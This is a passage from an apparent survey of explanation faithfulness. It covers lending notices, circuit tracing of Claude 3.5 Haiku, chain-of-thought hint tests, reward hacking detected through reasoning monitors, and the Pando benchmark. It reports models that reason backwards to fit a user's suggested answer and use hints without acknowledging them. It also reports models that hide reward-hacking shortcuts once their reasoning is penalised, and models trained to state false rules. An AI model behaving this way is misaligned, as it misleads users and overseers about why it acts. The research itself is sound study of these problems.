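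Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed a related pair of measures in 2020 for explanations that select a set of words, R, as the reason for a prediction. If s is the model's score for the class it predicted, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

An explanation does well if its comprehensiveness is high, meaning that the prediction weakens without the selected words, and its sufficiency is low, meaning that those words support the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the original score minus the value that Warnecke and colleagues report, so the two measures rank explanations of the same length in the same order if the deletions are the same.

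Neither measure uses the exact attribution scores. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does. If φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input, then

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I is how far the attribution predicts the score will fall, and the term in square brackets is how far it actually falls. The researcher chooses which changes to average over, and a perfect attribution gets 0.

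### The problem with deleting things

All these measures run the model on altered inputs, such as a review with half its words missing. These inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop in the score may be due to their strangeness rather than the lost information.

The fields in a loan application have no obvious blank value. Setting income to zero describes someone with no income, which would probably make a refusal more likely. Setting late payments to zero describes a perfect payment record, which might contradict a debt collection entry in the same file.

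Sara Hooker and colleagues responded to this objection in 2019 with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on examples with deletions, the deletions no longer make the test examples unlike its training data.

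This works in the toy X-ray example, where the correct explanation produces the larger fall in accuracy. Suppose one explanation correctly names the tag and another names the lungs. If the hospital blanks out the tags and retrains, the best remaining rule uses the lungs, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. If it blanks out the lungs and retrains, the new model can still use the tag, so accuracy stays at 95%.

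But suppose that staff also put a sticker on exactly the same patients, and that the original model learned the tag and ignored the sticker. After the hospital removes the tags, the new model learns the sticker and still scores 95%, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible result. ROAR has measured whether the rest of the data can replace the information in the tag, not whether the original model used it. Lending data contain many such substitutes, because people who miss payments on one account often miss them on others. ROAR also measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular applicant's notice is right.

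Another response is to replace a fact with a realistic value, such as that of a typical approved applicant. This avoids the strangest inputs and keeps the original model, but somebody has to decide which applicant counts as typical.

### A refusal with two separate grounds

Measures can also disagree when deletion is straightforward and everyone knows the model's rule. Suppose a model gives an application a refusal score of 0.9 if the applicant has both late payments and high debt, or both a short credit history and low income, and 0.1 otherwise. An applicant has all four problems, and the lender wants to send a notice with two reasons. Deleting a problem means replacing it with a good record, such as no late payments.

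| Reasons in the notice | Score with only these problems | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these problems | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short history, low income | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Late payments, short history | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

"Late payments, high debt" has the best possible sufficiency, because those problems alone would lead to a refusal. It has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because the short history and low income would still lead to a refusal without the late payments and high debt. Every notice that takes one problem from each ground, such as "late payments, short history", gets the opposite result on both measures, and no two-reason notice does well on both.

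The choice matters to the applicant. Someone who reads "late payments, high debt" learns of two problems that were together enough for a refusal, but could fix both and be refused again. Fixing late payments and a short history instead would get them the loan, although those two problems alone would never have caused a refusal.

A notice that lists any three of the problems gets the best result on both measures. It contains one complete ground, and deleting the three listed problems leaves only one, which isn't enough for a refusal. But the notice omits a fourth problem that matters exactly as much as the others. The CFPB's comment forbids leaving out a principal reason, and four reasons are still few enough to be useful, so the lender should name them all. The measures disagree here mainly because the notice is too short for the decision.

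Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which deletions the researcher tries. Suppose one explanation gives all four problems a score of 0, and another gives each of them 0.2, which is how SHAP would divide the 0.8 difference between this applicant and someone with none of the problems. If the researcher deletes one problem at a time, the refusal score never changes, so the first explanation has a perfect infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.04. If the researcher deletes two at a time, the refusal score falls by 0.8 for four of the six possible pairs, so the first explanation has an infidelity of 0.43 and the second has 0.16.

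### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this can happen without such a symmetrical rule. Their model has four features and gives the input being explained a score of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three attributions, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the two top-ranked features of each.

| Attribution scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
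|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The attribution in the top row is perfect on infidelity because the test deletes one feature at a time, and the attribution's scores exactly match the resulting drops in the model's output. But features 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. Deleting feature 3 lowers the output by 2 points and deleting feature 4 lowers it by 1, while deleting both lowers it by 19. Only a test that deletes them together shows how much the model depends on them.

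Shanklin and colleagues argue that every such measure combines three choices. Somebody chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

faithfulness(e) = A over ω from ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

where e is the explanation, ν determines which comparisons ω to make, ℓ assesses the model's response to each one, and A aggregates the assessments, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with the stated reasons deleted, and counts a fall in the score as favourable. Sufficiency also makes one comparison, but it deletes everything except the stated reasons and counts a high score as favourable. The researchers rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as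 well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues prefer the third reason, that everyone wants the explanation to be true of the model, but an explanation such as "late payments, high debt" is ambiguous. It could mean that these problems were enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. In the worked example, the first claim is true and the second is false. A measure can test only one claim at a time, so whoever uses it has to decide which claim the explanation makes and justify that decision by the explanation's purpose.

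This is convincing for the eight measures, though partly because of which measures the scheme admits. All eight judge an explanation by comparing the model's outputs on different inputs. Some researchers do have a rival idea of faithfulness, that an explanation must describe the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures that compare outputs.

### A bank's procedure for selecting reasons

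The Wells Fargo procedure gave them a practical case. Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank published it in 2022. It groups related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history, and uses an approved profile as a reference. It then divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors. It does this in the same way as SHAP, except that it switches factors between the applicant's actual values and the reference's. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher number is worse for the applicant. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

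The procedure contains no explicit measure of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it implies one. Suppose a notice N names k factors. Pick a group of factors D at random, change them to the reference's values, and record both the fall in the score and the share of the notice's factors that were in the group. The notice's implied faithfulness is

correlation between s(x) − s(x with D changed) and |N ∩ D| / k

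over many such groups, with more weight on groups that contain very few or nearly all of the factors. The notice with the highest correlation is always the one that the bank's procedure selects. This makes it possible to ask whether the correlation is a good test of what a notice is supposed to claim.

The first choice is which reference to use. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, and their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues would use someone close to the approval line, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval.

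Two correct calculations from the same model can rank the reasons for a refusal differently, depending on which applicant is used for comparison. Suppose each late payment adds 0.5 to the score, and every ten percentage points of income spent on debt add 0.4. The refused applicant has three late payments and spends 60% of their income on debt. Compared with a barely approved applicant who has one late payment and spends 40%, late payments add 1.0 to the score and debt adds 0.8, so late payments rank first. Compared with an excellent applicant who has no late payments and spends 15%, late payments add 1.5 and debt adds 1.8, so debt ranks first.

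The purpose of the notices is a stronger reason than Regulation B for using barely approved applicants as the reference. One of the two selection methods in the CFPB's comment uses people who just passed, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, but the other uses the average of all applicants.

The treatment of factors that work together is harder to settle. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a two-reason notice names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the entry for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the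 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a model applies the same penalty for either or both of two problems, and an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any importance. Similarly, no single correction would help the applicant with two separate grounds for refusal. The bank's procedure would give that applicant's four problems equal shares, so it would have to break a tie to choose two of them. The tie-break would determine which measure the notice did well on.

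Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who divides joint effects this way should justify using that division to choose which reasons an applicant sees. They don't propose a replacement for the bank's rule. In their example, a four-reason notice would help because it would name all four factors. With a few dozen factors, though, the same problem could affect the last reasons listed.

### Whether the disagreement discredits the measures

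Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Another study, by Steve Azzolin and colleagues, suggested that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal for at least some neural networks that process graphs.

The refusal with two grounds is good evidence that disagreement between measures does not by itself prove unreliability. The rule is known and the calculations are exact, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the notices in opposite orders because they measure different things.

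The two measures also agree in penalizing some false reasons, while favoring different sets of true ones. Suppose the model receives the applicant's length of residence and ignores it. A notice that says "late payments, length of residence" gets the worst possible result on both measures, since late payments alone wouldn't cause a refusal and the other three problems would cause one without them. But "late payments, high debt, length of residence" still has perfect sufficiency, even though length of residence is a false reason and the CFPB's comment doesn't allow it. A lender could catch the error by changing length of residence in many different applications and seeing that the score never changes.

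The sceptics have a stronger case when a measure fails at its own task. In the simulation by Cardozo and colleagues, one measure of heat maps gave pure noise almost the same score as perfect maps, which is unacceptable whatever the measure's purpose. Unnatural inputs are a similar defect if they make a score fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Researchers can look for such defects by testing measures on models with known rules. Shanklin and colleagues' scheme can't replace these tests, because it helps researchers decide what to measure, and a measure with the right target can still be inaccurate.

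Their scheme also leaves many choices to whoever applies it. In the bank's case, the purpose of the notices gave reasons to prefer one kind of reference but didn't settle how to treat joint effects, and the researchers left the choices of assessment and aggregation for later work. A lender could try several measures and report whichever one favours the notices it already sends. Shanklin and colleagues cite Sebastian Bordt and colleagues on a closely related danger, that ambiguity lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest. Publishing the choices and their justification, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would let others object to them. Publication would work better if lenders had to make the choices before seeing the results, and if a regulator could run the model to check the results.

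## Language models explaining their own arithmetic and answers

Anyone can ask a language model to explain itself, whereas a lender needs a separate method to get reasons out of a scoring model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. The model answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

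Schools teach addition this way, but tracing the computation inside the model revealed a different procedure for 36 + 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

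Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate within 5 of the true sum identifies the right one. Here the estimate was off by 3. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the rough path uses both numbers in full.

The model's explanation is partly right, since the model handles 6 + 9 separately, apparently using a memorised table. But the traced computation has no step for carrying the 1 and none for 3 + 5 + 1. Checking the answer doesn't reveal this mismatch, because both procedures give 95. Their errors would probably differ, though. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, while a bad rough estimate could lead to either 85 or 105.

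Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, where people who add two-digit numbers usually carry the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, and no text describes the resulting procedure. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary classifier had the same defect, because its explanations came from an attached text generator trained on human reasons. Here one network both adds and explains, which makes the explanation look more like first-hand knowledge than it is.

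Most readers would take the model's explanation as a report of how it got 95, because it described carrying the 1 in the past tense, as a step it had taken. They would read it this way even though people often ask "how did you get that?" when they want a justification, which carrying the 1 does provide.

### How circuit tracing works

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the tracing method. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process the information at each word. The neurons in those other layers are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute for the layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it consists of features, but it imitates the calculation the layers perform instead of only rebuilding a layer's activity. The transcoder for Claude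 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

To explain one answer, the researchers run the substitute on the same prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term wherever the substitute's activity differs from the original's. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They prune the resulting graph of features and connections to its most important parts, then group related features by hand.

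Someone also has to interpret each feature. For addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for "the sum is near 92" would appear as a diagonal band, and one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" would appear as a regular grid of dots.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is open to Rudin's objection that an imitation can match a model's outputs by using different information. Lindsey and colleagues answer this with experiments on the original model. For instance, it correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a step for Texas in between. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". (The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems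 to use the two-step route and a shortcut together.)

The model's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when it predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

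These experiments are good evidence that the last-digit path exists and affects what the model writes. The evidence that the model doesn't carry is weaker, because the researchers found no carrying step in a graph that they call incomplete. But they did trace the answer 95 in the conversation and found the same kinds of feature as in the sum alone, so the model hadn't switched methods in the conversation.

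The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are successes. Even in those, the graph captures a small fraction of what happens in the model. The researchers copy the attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph can't show why the model used one word of the prompt and not another. Some experiments are also weaker tests than they look, because when the researchers hold features at altered values up to a certain layer, direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Nobody has a complete and correct graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare theirs with, which is one reason other researchers test such tools on models with planted rules.

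### A calculation done backwards

In the addition example, the model wrote its explanation after answering. Many models now write their reasoning first, in a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the chain of thought was not a record of how the model reached its answer, though it is natural to read it as one.

The model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer, then presented 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine.

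The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so someone who checked the step with a calculator might have attributed the difference to rounding. Changing the hint was a better test, and when the researchers did so, the reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. For an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model always got 8 and ended with the correct answer, although its reasoning sometimes included second-guessing. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the model away from 0.8.

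The same model can write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an unfaithful one for another. The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, and they concede that auditing would be harder without one. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, since that depends on attention.

### The hint test

Circuit tracing requires access to a model's internals and a good deal of skilled work. Changing the hint requires neither, and researchers have turned it into a standard counterfactual test for chains of thought. They put a multiple-choice question to a model twice, once as it stands and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The rate they report is

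P( chain acknowledges the hint, given that a₀ ≠ h and a₁ = h )

where h is the hinted option, a₀ is the answer without the hint and a₁ is the answer with it. If a hint changes 300 answers out of 1,000 and the chain acknowledges it in 75 of those, the rate is 25%. The other 700 questions don't count.

A low rate of acknowledging the hint is strong evidence that the chains of thought are unfaithful, because they leave out something that changed the answer. A high rate is weaker evidence that they are faithful, since a chain can acknowledge the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

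Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased their prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by ordering the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the option the bias favoured, but their explanations didn't mention the bias. Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering.

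In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length wasn't a sign of candour. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for following hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

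### Newer models, and how much the grader matters

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did.

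Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a similar gap between two smaller models on hard science questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%.

These studies used different graders, so their results don't establish that reasoning models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. The choice of grader can change the result substantially. Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a professor suggests an answer, agreement between graders fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

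The results for the professor hint suggest why. A language model used as a grader classified 53.9% of the chains of thought as acknowledging the hint. In a second analysis of almost the same cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning for words such as "professor" and "expert" and found at least one in 97.5% of cases. A chain can easily mention the professor without stating that the suggestion decided the answer. For example, it might note the professor's view, state that the problem will be solved independently, and then argue for the same option. The mention would help someone looking for suspicious cases, but the chain would still be a false explanation of the answer.

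The second analysis also compared the reasoning with the final answer that users read. In 55.4% of the cases, the hint's keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both 32.4% of the time, in neither 11.8% of the time, and only in the answer 0.5% of the time. These proportions varied a lot with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Cases where the model followed it | Keywords only in the reasoning |
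|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer to stay consistent with | 652 | 72.2% |
| Leaked or unauthorised information | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Information about the grading | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's suggestion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate when Young graded its reasoning, but in 92.5% of its cases the keywords did not appear in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none of them in its 819 answers. A user who sees only the answers would therefore learn almost nothing about what influenced these two models, even if their reasoning acknowledged it.

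Young suggests in the first paper that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, but the counts don't establish that. The reasoning is typically thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, so a much shorter answer will leave out most of it, with or without a hint. Longer texts are also more likely to contain keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent" for unrelated reasons. The second paper proposes a more benign cause, that training often rewards only the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning and the answer text to match.

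Another problem with the rarer hints is that some answers counted as following them may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. In the second paper, a model counts as following a hint whenever its answer matches the hinted option instead of the correct one. If the hint didn't affect the answer, a chain that doesn't mention it leaves out nothing relevant. Only 186 answers in about 6,000 attempts matched the visual pattern, so ordinary mistakes could account for many of them. This matters less for the leaked information, since more than half of the answers matched it.

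Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend even more on the hint's content than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate for DeepSeek-R1 would average over that difference, so it would depend on which hints the researchers included.

### When the task needs the reasoning

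In 2025 the evaluation group METR and a separate team led by Scott Emmons replied that results like these are less worrying than they seem. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), both noted that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

To follow a hint, a model only has to pick the option that the professor picked, and it can do that internally whatever explanation it writes. Adding 36 and 59 is also easy enough to do without writing. But if a calculation is too long for the model to hold all the steps internally, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a made-up result would usually lead to a wrong answer. For the same reason, a model planning something complicated that its developers wouldn't want may have to write down at least part of the plan.

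OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a model in training and look for reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without doing it, for example by getting a program past its tests without fixing the bug. The paper reports that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting such cases. The model's reasoning often plainly stated a plan to subvert the task. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning was fully faithful, but it didn't have to be complete for GPT-4o to catch the hacks.

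Jia and colleagues make the distinction precise. For a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, they ask three things of a faithful chain:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so once you have read the chain, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer
- necessity: changing the chain changes the answer

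The hint test checks whether a chain of thought is complete, whereas METR and Emmons rely mainly on whether it is necessary. A chain can have one property without the other. For example, a model might need every line of its reasoning to solve a hard problem but fail to mention a hint that determined which of two methods it tried first.

Necessity is difficult to measure. One way is to block the model's access to its own chain of thought and see how much its answer shifts. When Jia and colleagues did this, they expected larger shifts for Qwen3-8B, the model that acknowledged its hints more often, but found smaller ones. They put more trust in a gradient-based measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to the chain and to the prompt.

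Du and colleagues measured how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's final answer. They took Qwen3 models' solutions to maths problems, restarted the model 50 times from each point in the reasoning, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that rate compared with what the model would typically have written instead. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time made no difference, but the second led it to a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

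The two sentences look almost the same. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only a little with correct ones. So even when some of the reasoning steps affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which ones.

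Results on the harder problems support METR and Emmons. Solutions to difficult competition questions almost always contained at least one important step, while solutions to easier ones contained them less often. Du and colleagues also report a result that seems to point the other way. In the smallest model, turning on extended reasoning raised the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But their measure shows whether a particular step was decisive, not whether the model needed to reason in writing. Each restart from the first step includes all the reasoning that follows. If the model would find some valid route to the answer nearly every time, no single step would look important, even if it could never have answered without writing.

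The reply also depends on what models can't do without writing out their reasoning, and that is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. A later model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning on a task where an earlier one did. The study also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Neither ability proves that a model is hiding anything, and OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies, but it expects them to make future models harder to monitor.

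Developers may not notice such an ability at the time. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this control, and that the test didn't exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Penalising a model when its reasoning describes a shortcut may remove the description without stopping the model from using the shortcut.

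Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, estimates the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing run. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

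These percentages measure different things. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126. The number it did not mention therefore quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth. The much larger fall in hacking-related words suggests that the model also became less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Anyone who tracked only those words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was getting worse.

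Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run after the reasoning was no longer visible, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs.

A penalty on the reasoning can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90%. Passing earns 1 point, and reasoning that mentions the shortcut loses half a point.

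| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't mention it | 0.9 |

Penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut makes an honest solution earn more reward than an openly stated shortcut. But taking a shortcut without mentioning it earns even more, and training strengthens whichever behaviour earns the most reward among those the model already tries. In Google's run, the model already left about one in nine of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, so training could strengthen that behaviour without any intention to deceive. A perfect detector of shortcuts in the solutions would remove the advantage of leaving them unmentioned, but it would also make penalising the reasoning unnecessary.

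When training rewards an explanation for how it looks, the explanation can change while the learned rule stays the same. The reward depends on whether the stated rule is acceptable, and changing the stated rule is often easier than changing the learned one. Suppose the toy X-ray classifier were penalised for every heat map that highlights the metal tag but still rewarded for correct labels. If the heat maps could change independently of the classifier, they would shift to the lungs while the classifier went on using the tag.

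Not every reward that affects the reasoning does this damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sorts rewards by whether they conflict with an informative chain of thought, support it or do neither. In one example of conflict, which involved no misbehaviour, a length penalty led a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking.

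Developers can unintentionally influence a model's written reasoning during training. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against doing so. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar incidents at Anthropic. It argues that they give a misleading picture of current models, because observers might mistake bad behaviour for an honest error when the reasoning looks innocent. Later models could also learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning if developers use the affected chains of thought to start their training. The critique acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on chains of thought, so the incidents weaken its safety claims less than they would weaken those of a company that did.

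Jia and colleagues try to make a model's reasoning more faithful by changing how the model learns from its reward. The reward itself stays the same and does not depend on what the reasoning says. In one version, the part of the model that produces the answer has no direct access to the prompt during each training update, so it has to get its information from the chain of thought. They tested such changes on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, correct 75% of the time, and on code repair, where a model could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table. Ordinary training could produce a model that used the table while its reasoning described a genuine search for the bug. With the altered training, the reasoning revealed such shortcuts more often.

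The researchers also report better scores on their gradient measures, but these measures partly track the connections that the training weakens. The increase in admissions is more convincing, because the model was not rewarded for them.

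## Testing interpretability tools on models with a known rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by randomly chosen rules, then measured which tools helped an investigator work out those rules. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier taken a similar approach by adding hospital tags to X-rays.

### Models that decide which cars to buy

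In one of the three scenarios, a model reads a description of a car and answers whether to buy it. The description always gives the same ten fields: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior, condition (new or used), year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The other scenarios are about choosing a film and breaking a safety policy.

Each rule is a decision tree, a branching series of tests on one to four of the fields. One of the simplest rules is to buy the car if it is used. A two-field rule might be to buy used cars under $50,000 and new cars over $50,000. The rules don't have to make sense, so nobody can guess them from knowing about cars.

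Zhong and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples each and kept those that followed their rule in more than 95% of new cases. They made 20 models in each of three conditions for each combination of scenario and number of fields. Models in the first condition learned only to answer yes or no. Models in the second also learned to explain their answers truthfully, for example "yes, because the car is used and costs under $50,000". Models in the third used the true rule to decide but confidently stated a different rule that shared no fields with it, such as "yes, because the car is black and has more than five seats".

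### Predicting ninety decisions from ten

To score a tool, the researchers showed an investigating agent the model's decisions on ten of 100 cars, along with the tool's output for those ten. The agent consisted of two language models. GPT-5.1 wrote its guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90 cars. The score is the share of those 90 predictions that matched the model's decisions. Random guessing would score about 50%.

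The comparison is meant to remove what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If an auditor finds a model's rule with an interpretability tool but could have found it by asking the model, the tool deserves little credit. Many evaluations can't rule this out because they let auditors question the model freely. Here every agent sees the same ten decisions and can't ask for more. One agent gets nothing else, and another also gets the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtain by starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

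The paper proves that a tool can improve the best achievable predictions only if its output contains information about the model's next decision that is missing from the ten decisions, the explanation and the description of the new car. The less such information there is, the smaller the possible improvement. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, a tool can add nothing. Otherwise the limit is loose, and would allow a gain of five percentage points from as little as 0.007 bits of new information per decision, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

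However, the proof covers only the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 may predict less well. A tool could therefore help GPT-5.1 by highlighting a pattern it missed in the ten decisions.

### What the tools added

The researchers tested two gradient methods. One measures how strongly each field's words affect the balance between "yes" and "no". The other, relevance patching (RelP), changes some steps of the same backward calculation. They also tested sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which takes the activity at a middle layer and lists the words the model would write if it stopped there.

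The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all three scenarios. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

| Added to the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
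| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as using any of the tools. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods raised the agent's score by roughly 3 to 5 points over its score with the ten decisions alone. The other three tools made no reliable difference.

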